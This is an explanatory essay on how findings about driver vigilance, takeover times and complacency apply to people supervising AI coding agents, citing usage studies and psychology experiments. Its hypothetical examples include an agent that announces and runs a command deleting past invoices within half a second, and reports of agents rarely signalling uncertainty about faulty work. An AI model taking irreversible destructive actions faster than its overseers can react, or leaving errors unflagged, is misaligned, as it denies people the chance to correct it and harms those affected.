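# Vigilance and complacency when work is delegated to AI agents: what driving research does and does not explain

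## Supervising a car and delegating work to an agent

When a person supervises automation, a machine carries out a task while the person stays responsible for the result. Psychologists have studied this mostly in aviation and more recently in cars, and they have repeatedly found two problems. People who watch for rare events tend to catch fewer of them as the watch goes on, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. People who have seen automation work well for a long time tend to check it less than its real error rate warrants, which researchers call complacency.

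AI agents have made another kind of supervision common. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages. People give it a task and look at the result afterwards. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The driving research is an obvious source of predictions about how well these people will supervise agents, but how much of it applies depends on how similar the two tasks are.

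### The driver

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for cars. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full) and excludes systems that only warn the driver, because a warning does not change who drives. Levels 2 and 3 are the relevant ones here because at both, a person in the driver's seat backs up the machine.

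At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the person is still the driver. PAVE (2026), a public education campaign on automated vehicles, instructs drivers in a handout, "You must constantly supervise these support features." Suppose a Level 2 car on a motorway reaches a stretch where the lane paint has worn away, and it begins to drift toward a concrete barrier. The car may not raise an alarm. The safety engineer Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the supervisor has to notice the problem and intervene, and that a drive can go from normal to a fatal crash in roughly five to ten seconds.

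At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system handles all of the driving within certain conditions. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road safety regulator, gives the driver one remaining duty, to be available to take over on request. On the same stretch of motorway, a Level 3 car that works as designed detects that it can no longer follow the lane and issues a request. The driver then has to look up, work out what is going on and steer. The time this takes is called the takeover time, and much of the driving literature is about measuring it.

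### The person who delegates

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the model chooses an action, software executes it, and the model receives the outcome, repeating these steps until the task counts as complete. The result is often a pull request, a set of proposed changes that developers inspect before merging them into the main program. Delegation is asynchronous when the person hands over the task, leaves the agent to work unwatched and looks at the result later.

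Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a function that totals what each customer owes at the end of the month, and then goes to a meeting. The agent writes the function, writes some tests, runs them and says it has finished. But the function adds up purchases and never subtracts refunds, so a customer who returned a coat will still get a bill for it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent Claude Code, found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only about 20% of the decisions on how to do it. A short instruction leaves many decisions about how to do the work open, such as whether to count refunds, and the agent makes them. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a side panel that displays such decisions while the agent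 is still running. It helped participants notice decisions they had never specified and would otherwise have seen only in the finished output.

### Five differences

| | Car drifting toward a barrier | Billing function that ignores refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard visible? | Yes: the gap to the barrier shrinks in plain view | No: the code runs, and ordinary bills come out right |
| When does it appear? | During the drive, at a moment the driver cannot predict | While the agent works, before the person looks |
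| How long does the person have? | Seconds | Until a wrong bill goes out, perhaps weeks |
| Does the person choose when to look? | No: Level 2 demands constant watching, and at Level 3 the request fixes the moment | Yes, and the person may choose not to look at all |
| Does a miss become known? | Yes, at once, as a collision | Only if someone checks or a customer complains |

The contrast in visibility is less clear-cut than the table suggests. When a car's software loses track of a lane marking, the driver sees only the movement that follows. Many agent errors, meanwhile, are visible. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach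 (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Someone glancing at the screen has a fair chance of spotting errors like these. The billing function would show none of these signs, because the agent is on task, its approach is simple and the change is the right size.

Watching more closely may not help much either. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and 10 of them often watched the agent work to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But the participants mostly found the running record of the agent's steps illegible, and one regularly missed the moment when a run finished despite watching for it. The sample is small and comes from a single technology company, so the proportions mean little. Still, the complaint suggests a difference from driving, since a person who checks the agent's record may see nothing they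 can use, whereas a driver can see the barrier by looking at the road.

The time available differs by orders of magnitude. Speed and distance set the driver's limit, while the developer's depends on what happens next to the work, here the monthly billing run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a Claude model made these judgements and considered each action in isolation. Writing the function that doesn't account for refunds would count as reversible, since anyone can edit a file. The bills it later produces are much harder to take back, and they may go out through a system that involves no agent.

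Carmakers can intervene when a driver chooses not to watch the road. Koopman describes systems that track eye movements with a camera, and argues that the automation should not run when the driver is not paying attention. The closest equivalent in Claude Code is a default setting that requires the user to approve each action, but users can turn it off.

A driver who overlooks the drift finds out almost immediately, but a developer who overlooks the missing refunds sees no sign of the error that afternoon. The agent is unlikely to point it out. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions, that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that errors typically surface only when users inspect the output.

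### Hits, misses and false alarms

Supervising a car and checking an agent's work both require a person to judge whether something is wrong, and psychologists describe such judgements with signal detection theory. Suppose a reviewer checks a function that an agent wrote. If the function has a defect, flagging it is a hit and passing it is a miss. If the function is correct, flagging it is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection.

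Sensitivity and the criterion separately determine how often each of these happens. Sensitivity is how well the person tells errors from correct work. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before calling something an error. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 functions, of which 20 have defects. She flags 14 of the 20, a hit rate of 0.70, and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 0.10. After a bad week she becomes more suspicious. She flags 18 of the 20, which looks like a large improvement, but she also wrongly flags 24 of the 80 correct ones.

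The usual measure of sensitivity is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false alarm rate and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Her $d'$ is about 1.8 in both weeks, so she has not become better at recognising a defect. Her criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, fell from about 0.38 to −0.38, so she now needs less evidence before she objects.

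The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reviewer with a strict criterion may only need a reason to be more suspicious, but one with low sensitivity needs better evidence, such as a test that includes a refund. Urging her to be careful will mostly produce false alarms.

Driving researchers use the same terms. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button when they saw a vehicle stopped unsafely in their lane and did nothing when it had stopped safely. Performance held steady over time in manual driving, but with partial automation, false alarms rose and drivers became worse at telling hazards from non-hazards. The poorer discrimination suggests a loss of sensitivity, whereas more false alarms alone could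 have meant merely that drivers had become more willing to press the button.

The terms carry over to reviewing, except that a hit does not have to be as fast as it does on the road. A driver who recognises the danger only as the car touches the barrier has missed it, but if the bills go out on Friday, a reviewer can find the refund defect as late as Thursday with the same result as finding it on Monday. The hit rate for a single review is therefore the chance that the review finds an error that is present, called the detection probability, $r$.

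### How much agent work goes unwatched

People do not yet usually leave a coding agent working while they attend a meeting. Anthropic's February 2026 study measured turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Long unwatched jobs were rare. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42.

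People also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%, and interruptions had risen from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would make the experienced user rather like a Level 2 driver. But an interruption only shows that the user was watching during that turn. For the other 91% of turns, the data do not distinguish users who watched and were satisfied from users who were not watching.

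In newer data, too, most turns are short and a few are very long. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected by September 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. These users were open-source developers who volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on company customers in spring 2026, gives a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Those durations include idle time, and in one of the long runs an agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build to finish. Human involvement was low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile.

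Counting turns understates how much time goes to long turns, since one 55-minute turn takes as long as 165 turns of 20 seconds. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of how long the user is absent, because someone may watch a 40-minute turn from start to finish. It also excludes the time after the agent stops, and the output of a 40-second job may sit unread for a day. Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover interactive sessions, and its June report says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity.

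The heaviest users cannot watch everything their agents do. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex agents running for 2.5 hours on a day in June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent time a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. OpenAI staff are not typical, and about two thirds of Codex users in other organisations never had two agents working at once in the week studied. But people outside the company are also delegating bigger jobs. Among individual users, the share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6% within about half a year of December 2025.

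The developer's log *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes an extreme case of delegation, a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. A managing agent approved each plan, another agent built the feature and recorded a video of it working, two more reviewed the change, and the manager merged it and started the next. None of these steps needed a person. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers delegated review to agents more extensively than any other part of supervision, although some still read the work themselves after several rounds of agent review, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors." If the plan for a billing function leaves out the rule for refunds, that omission can get through every stage of a process like Blahunka's unless a reviewing agent happens to raise it.

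## Why reaction time matters in driving

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 70 mph on a motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry in its lane. Seven seconds before it would hit the lorry, it asks the driver to take over. The car covers about 31 metres every second, so the lorry is 219 metres away. A driver who needs three seconds to take control uses up about 94 metres. That leaves 125 metres, and hard braking on a dry road would stop the car in about 61. A driver who needs six seconds has only 31 metres left, which is not enough to stop.

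A takeover can be safe only if the takeover time is shorter than the time budget, which is the time the driver has before it is too late to avoid the hazard:

$$T_{\text{takeover}} < T_{\text{budget}}$$

If the driver can avoid the collision only by braking, the time budget is the roughly five seconds after the request in which they have to start. Researchers usually measure the budget up to the collision itself, which makes it seven seconds. By that measure, a driver who starts braking after six seconds is within the budget but still hits the lorry. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) deal with this by dividing the time budget into the takeover time and a takeover buffer, the time left for the manoeuvre.

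Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, trace the steps of a takeover from perceiving the request to steering or braking. A driver reading a phone message hears the tone, looks up at the road, works out that a lorry ahead is not moving and that the next lane is free, puts the phone down and steers. The order can vary, and a driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is ahead. Many experimenters stop timing when the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver with a short takeover time has therefore acted quickly but may not yet have understood the situation.

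### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They also responded about 1.4 seconds faster to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although only a handful of studies compared them. The driver's age had no consistent effect.

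Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when the experiment gave them a larger time budget. This suggests that takeover time partly depends on how quickly people choose to act. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so they may be slow because they are being careful.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested takeovers that were not urgent. In a simulator at 70 mph, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the automation, and were asked to take over during ordinary motorway driving. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car travels between 59 and about 800 metres. Drivers reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. The slowest driver might have reacted much faster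 with a lorry ahead, so the study does not show that people need 25 seconds in an emergency. It is more relevant to planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, where Eriksson warned that a lead time of seven seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly.

The slowest responses matter most for safety, and averages tend to hide them. The averages that Zhang and colleagues pooled exclude drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are. Nearly all of the studies also used simulators, which may make people look slower than they are. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite an on-road study in which drivers responded faster than they had in a simulator.

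Experimenters have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In ten of the studies behind those recommendations, Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, so most of the budget came after the driver took control. If the budget is very long, the driver may see no reason for the request and treat it as a false alarm.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a later simulator experiment by the same group, with 57 drivers. The car travelled at 100 km/h and always issued its takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a crash blocking the lane. Each driver took over nine times, with varying traffic and a memory task of varying difficulty. Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking and sharper steering, and drivers generally wanted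 more than seven seconds.

Takeovers went best when drivers had a buffer of five to six seconds left after responding. The time budget was always seven seconds, so these drivers had responded within one to two seconds. They may have been more skilled or had an easier scene to deal with, so the experiment doesn't show that slower drivers would do as well if the car gave them more time.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long each driver will need to take over, then add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. A driver predicted to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need five would get 10.30. These buffers are based on what drivers said they would prefer, and nobody in the experiment drove with a time budget adjusted in this way.

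### Taking control before looking at the road

In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) recorded where people looked during a takeover on public roads. Thirty Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that seemed to drive itself, while a driver in the back seat secretly controlled it. When a takeover request came, the participants had six seconds to switch the automation off by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel.

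At the moment of the request, 37% of gaze was on the road. One second later this had fallen to 8%, because many participants had looked down at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. Their attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to about 71%, the level in ordinary driving. At 80 km/h, the higher of the two speed limits on the route, a car travels 333 metres in 15 seconds.

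A driver can therefore be in control after 2.7 seconds and still fail to notice a stationary car ahead. Part of the delay may come from the design of the request to take over, and a display projected onto the windscreen might shorten it. Where drivers look is also only a rough guide to what they understand, since people can look at a hazard without recognising it.

### Four premises

A reaction time is the interval between the appearance of a hazard and a person's response to it. It helps to predict whether the person can prevent harm if four premises hold:

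1. The hazard shows itself. Otherwise there is nothing to react to.
2. Someone can date its onset. Otherwise there is no point from which to start the clock.
3. The deadline is short. If the person has a week, a difference of three seconds is irrelevant.
4. The person is present. Otherwise the interval mostly measures how long they were away.

All four hold for the lorry, although the driver may be present without paying much attention. One of the Volvo participants looked away from the road for about five minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues told eight professional driving assessors in a similar car that they could take their eyes off the road, but the assessors generally kept monitoring it. Even so, a driver is always in the seat, within reach of the controls and able to hear an alarm.

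The billing function that ignores refunds meets only the second premise, because the log would record when the agent wrote the faulty line. It doesn't meet the others because nothing looks wrong, the bills may not go out for weeks, and the developer is in a meeting.

### Cars that fail without a warning

Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a car's software loses track of the lane without detecting the error and so issues no takeover request. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) simulated this on a bend. At some point in each trial the automation began to steer slightly wrong, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. The drivers had to notice the drift and pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over.

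Mole and colleagues varied how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds has 3.2 seconds left if the car would have left the road after 4.7 seconds, but only half a second left if it would have done so after 2 seconds. Because the same reaction time can be much more dangerous in one case than in another, they used the time remaining at takeover as their main measure. Drivers reacted more slowly to milder failures, and a model built from the results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible scenarios.

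The first premise still holds here, since the drift is visible. The second is weaker. The experimenters knew when each failure began because they had programmed it, but on a real road nobody sees the moment the software loses the lane, so investigators would have to reconstruct it from the car's records.

A warning can also come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that issued takeover requests only about half a second before drifting out of their lane. That is less than the shortest of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis, so drivers who relied on the request would be little better off than with no warning.

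### Stopping an agent while it works

Suppose that on billing day the developer watches an agent email bills to 2,000 customers at five per second. She notices a wrong amount on the bill of a customer whose coat she remembers refunding. All four premises now hold. If she takes six seconds to understand the problem and press stop, another 30 bills go out, and if she takes a minute, 300 do. Every second of delay adds to the harm, though there is no single moment when it becomes too late, as there is with the lorry.

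If the agent announces that it will delete the table of past invoices and runs the command half a second later, the developer cannot stop it in time, even if she is watching and the announcement is clear. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment in which drivers took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a bright red stop sign, and the developer has to read a sentence and decide whether the deletion is a mistake. Pressing stop afterwards prevents the agent's next action but does not restore the invoices.

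Practice or closer attention will not help a person stop a single fast action by an agent. The software has to give the person time to react, for example by waiting ten seconds before it runs any command that deletes data. The delay helps only if someone is watching and can understand the agent's running record. If nobody is watching, the protection has to come from a backup, a rule that blocks the command, or a requirement that the agent ask first.

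### Permission prompts

When an agent shows a permission prompt, it stops and waits for the user's approval, whereas a car at 70 mph keeps moving while its driver thinks. The prompt is visible, the time it appears is known and the user is often at the screen, but the third premise fails because there is no deadline. If the user takes an hour to answer, the main harm is an hour's delay.

A fast response is therefore no longer a good sign in itself. If the prompt contains a 120-word script, someone who reads four words a second needs 30 seconds to read it, so a user who approves it after one second has not read it. Pipkorn and colleagues' drivers could likewise press the two buttons before they had looked properly at the road. Some quick approvals are sensible, since a regular user can recognise at a glance a command that runs the tests. But response time alone does not distinguish this user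 from one who approves everything. It would be more useful to know the detection probability, $r$, which is how often users reject a harmful command when one appears.

A user can also see a permission prompt without seeing the hazard. If the prompt is for running a file called "cleanup", the user has to open the file to find out that it deletes invoices.

### Where seconds still count

Reaction time still matters when a user is watching an agent do something harmful that is hard to undo and takes at least a few seconds, such as sending a long batch of emails or deleting files one after another. Most live interruptions are probably less urgent, because users usually interrupt when the agent has misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. A developer who stops such an agent ten seconds late usually loses ten seconds of its work.

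## The vigilance decrement

A user watching an agent email bills can stop a wrong one only if she notices it, and the vigilance decrement could make her miss it. Psychologists have studied the decrement since the 1940s, and driving researchers have found signs of it in people who supervise automated cars. Whether it affects people who review an agent's work depends on how they review it.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. Suppose an airport screener spots 18 of 20 test knives on her X-ray machine in the first half hour of a shift, and 14 of 20 in the second. The drop from 18 to 14 is the decrement. If she slept badly and spots 14 in each half hour, she may be tired, but she shows no decrement. If she misses a knife in the second minute because her phone buzzes, she was distracted. If she barely glances at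 the flight crew's bags because she has never found anything in one, she is complacent, and taking a break won't correct that.

In practice, the vigilance decrement overlaps with distraction and drowsiness. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes people in a decrement as vulnerable to both. To measure the decrement alone, an experimenter therefore has to start with rested people and take away their phones.

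### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar and sonar operators missed signals late in a watch. In the test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, equal steps, about one a second, for two hours. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and they had to report it. Detections fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes.

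*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on people's performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Eye strain is probably not the main cause, since a phone call gives the eyes little rest.

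### What makes the decrement larger

Researchers have closely studied how fast events arrive and whether the person has to remember what normal looks like. An event is anything the person has to judge, such as each step of the pointer. A signal is one of the few events that matter.

Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Parasuraman in which people listened for signals among sounds that arrived either 15 or 30 times a minute. For some listeners, each sound was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone hidden inside it, so they could judge each sound on its own. For others, each sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Over 45 minutes, hits fell in every group, but sensitivity fell only in the group with both the faster rate and the memory demand.

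See and colleagues (1995) later combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that the loss of sensitivity was more widespread. Sensitivity fell between the first and last parts of the watch by an average of 0.71, measured relative to the spread of the scores. It also fell in many slow tasks and in tasks that placed no demand on memory. Faster events went with a much larger loss when people compared physical features, such as brightness, against a remembered standard, and when they judged letters or digits with everything in view. Faster events went with a slightly smaller loss when people judged physical features with everything in view, or compared letters or digits against a remembered standard. Only four of the slow conditions used letters or digits, so the results for those tasks are uncertain.

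Faint and brief signals are also easier to miss. A radar operator at the end of a watch may overlook a small, dim dot but will probably notice a large, flashing one. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal remains present. If that is right, it matters a great deal for code review, because a faulty line stays in the file until someone changes it.

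### Seeing less, objecting less or not looking

The screener's hits could have fallen for three reasons. She may have become worse at telling knives from harmless objects, which is a loss of sensitivity. She may have started to require more evidence before stopping a bag, which is a stricter criterion. Or her attention may have lapsed for a few seconds at a time, and she took in nothing during those lapses.

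A loss of sensitivity and a change in criterion are hard to tell apart when false alarms are rare. Suppose the screener also checks 100 harmless bags in each half hour and never wrongly stops one. Her hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.70 while her observed false alarm rate stays at zero, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. But 100 bags are far too few to show whether her true false alarm rate also fell. If it fell from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 7,000, her $d'$ stayed at about 4.2 and only her criterion changed.

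Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate discuss, argued that many reported losses of sensitivity arise in this way. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. Most of the other words were everyday objects, which hardly anyone would mistake for an animal, but one group also saw the names of animals without four legs. When the researchers analysed only the responses to animal names, people had become more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling four-legged animals from the others.

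McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tried to separate the explanations by varying the strength of the signals. A psychometric curve plots how often people report a signal against its strength. If the screener loses sensitivity, the curve becomes flatter, because making a knife clearer improves her chances of reporting it by less than before. If her criterion becomes stricter, the whole curve shifts, because a knife has to be clearer before she reports it. If her attention lapses, the top of the curve drops, because she misses some knives in plain view. McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

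The evidence for the loss of sensitivity has since weakened. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the method to data from 553 people doing a different task, and attributed the decline to changes in the response criterion and to lapses. An online experiment, *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023), found decisive evidence for those two causes and no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also found that the two causes explain most of the decline. McCarley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), so both researchers who reported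 the loss of sensitivity in 2021 have since failed to find it.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a stricter criterion and for lapses than for a loss of sensitivity. Some of the average loss that See and colleagues calculated may be an artefact of rare false alarms, though Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task. A reviewer whose criterion became stricter would let doubtful cases pass, while a lapse could make her miss an error that she would normally spot at once.

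### Why detection falls

According to the underload theory, watching for rare events is so dull that people become less alert and look for something more interesting to think about. According to the overload theory, paying attention for a long time is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. According to a third account, resource control, people still have these resources but gradually lose control over how they use them, so more go to daydreaming.

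The overload theory fits the finding that fast events and memory demands often make the decline worse. People also find vigilance tasks stressful, which would be surprising if the problem were having too little to do. But Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest slowed the decline. If people had run out of some resource, it is not obvious why caring more would restore it. Chong and Baldwin add that the brain uses almost as much energy at rest as it does during a task, so the resource is unlikely to be energy.

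Chong and Baldwin treat the two older theories as descriptions of different kinds of fatigue. Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do, and active fatigue comes from prolonged mental effort. A bored driver and an overworked code reviewer could therefore both get worse over time, but for different reasons. Lupiáñez and colleagues also doubt that any single theory explains all the results.

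Expectations may explain why the criterion becomes stricter. Someone who starts out expecting a signal every minute, but gets one every five, will gradually need more evidence to decide that she has seen one. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this. This explanation concerns change during the watch, but rarity can also cause misses from the start.

### Drivers who supervise automation

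An automated car on a motorway seems well suited to producing a vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) mentions an analysis of one such car in which the driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 70 mph, that is about once every two to three and a half hours, whereas classic laboratory studies often used around 30 signals an hour.

McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 studies of drivers using partial automation, 18 of them in simulators, with drives lasting from two minutes to an hour. In one of the two on-road studies, 22 people drove on a highway and pressed a button on their finger whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with the automation on than when driving manually, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. In three of the other studies, drivers responded more slowly to emergencies as an automated drive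 went on.

Much of the remaining evidence compares automated driving with manual driving. In one experiment with 168 people, a parked van pulled out in front of the car after a drive of up to half an hour, and drivers who had been supervising automation reacted more slowly than those who had been driving manually. McWilliams and Ward count this as a sign of a vigilance decrement, but a person whose hands are off the wheel might react more slowly even in the first minute. Nine of the 20 studies staged only one emergency per drive, so it is difficult to tell whether any individual driver got worse during it.

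Greenlee and colleagues tracked performance in a simulator over 40 minutes and found a loss of sensitivity only with automation. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hazards drivers detected fell in both manual and automated driving. With automation, false alarms rose. A stricter criterion would have reduced them, so it cannot explain the result with automation.

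In Scanlon and colleagues' own experiment, 28 people each completed two one-hour simulated drives, one manual and one automated. Their eyes were closed more of the time in the automated drive, and brain activity associated with fatigue was stronger. Both measures rose over the hour in both drives. In the manual drive, people also weaved more as time went on. These are signs of fatigue, but they do not show how many hazards a driver would have missed.

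Several studies found little or no decline. McWilliams and Ward describe two in which drivers' responses did not slow significantly, one with 25 drivers watching for a particular billboard and the other with 22 watching for red cars. Responses also did not slow consistently when drivers had to pick out one of two sounds. A study of 30 drivers who faced two emergencies per drive found no significant difference between automated and manual driving.

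Some of these studies may have been too small to detect a decrement, and one of the experiments that used sounds had drives of only five minutes. The billboard and red-car studies found signs of a decrement on other measures. McWilliams and Ward also suggest that listening for sounds may have kept the drivers alert. That is plausible, but if every failure to find a decrement is attributed to the test keeping people alert, no result could count against the decrement. The evidence that supervising a car gets harder over time is reasonably good overall, though weaker than the evidence that supervising differs from driving.

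### Reading one finished piece of work

The argument that reviewers of agent work will suffer the same decline has four premises: the review is long, it is monotonous, something other than the reviewer sets the pace, and errors are rare. The laboratory work suggests adding a fifth, that the signal disappears if the person does not catch it in time.

The conditions that produce a vigilance decrement mostly don't clearly apply to the developer who returns from her meeting and spends ten minutes reading the billing function. Errors may well be rare, which is the only condition that clearly holds. Ten minutes is short compared with Mackworth's two-hour watch, although some rapid laboratory tasks produce a decline in under 20 minutes. She can also read a line twice or go and get a coffee, because the faulty line will still be there when she comes back.

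Reading code also differs greatly from watching a pointer. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used a touch-based version of the button task from driving research to measure people's mental load as they tried to understand code. Help from an AI increased the load, regardless of the code's length or the reader's experience, and the load stayed high after the researchers removed the AI. Participants had to understand the code and compare the AI's explanation with their own. This is evidence against describing the task as underload, but the overload theory would still predict a decline in vigilance if the work went on long enough.

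If the developer misses the refund error in those ten minutes, fading attention is an unlikely reason. She may have read every line carefully without thinking about refunds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing an agent, participants stayed active, but oversight failed because what they did was not really evaluation.

### Watching a live log

A person who watches an agent's running record is much closer to Mackworth's participants. The agent sets the pace, lines arrive quickly, and most of them need no response. She also has to remember what she asked for and which folders the agent should leave alone. A command that deletes invoices may scroll off the screen within seconds, and by the time she scrolls back to it, the invoices are gone.

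In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) asked professional air traffic controllers to supervise a largely automated traffic scenario for 45 minutes. The controllers' brain activity showed much the same signs of reduced vigilance that the researchers had found in students doing a simple reaction task. Professional experience evidently does not make people immune to the decrement, though brain activity is again only indirect evidence about missed problems.

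Watching an agent's log usually doesn't last long enough to cause a vigilance decrement, because most turns in Claude Code end within a minute. Between turns the user reads the result and types a new instruction, which probably helps in the same way as the telephone call in Mackworth's experiment. The risk is greatest for someone who watches one of the rare long runs from start to finish, or who spends an afternoon moving from one agent's log to another's without doing anything else.

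For these people, a well-timed sound might work better than a reminder to concentrate. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 39 people driving on a monotonous simulated motorway. Having road-sign messages read aloud helped the drivers process them and stay more vigilant throughout the drive. An agent's software could similarly play a tone before a risky command, if it did so rarely enough that people kept listening.

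### Clearing a long queue

Suppose instead that a developer arrives in the morning to find 40 changes that agents made overnight. Reviewing them at five minutes each will take more than three hours. The review is now prolonged, it may become monotonous if the changes look alike, and errors may be rare. She can still take breaks when she likes, although colleagues waiting for the changes may discourage her. Each error stays in view until she approves the change, so she has more time to find it than Mackworth's participants had to spot a jump.

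Programmers seem to get tired from this kind of work. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 participants three Python tasks and compared three ways of using the same AI model against working without AI. The AI made the tasks quicker and less demanding and improved the results, yet stress and fatigue rose from task to task. Part of the rise was accounted for by an index of how much checking people had to do, based on signs such as failed runs, rewritten code and pauses. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) likewise attributes programmers' fatigue to the many small decisions they make when judging an AI's output. This is closer to active fatigue than to the boredom of motorway driving.

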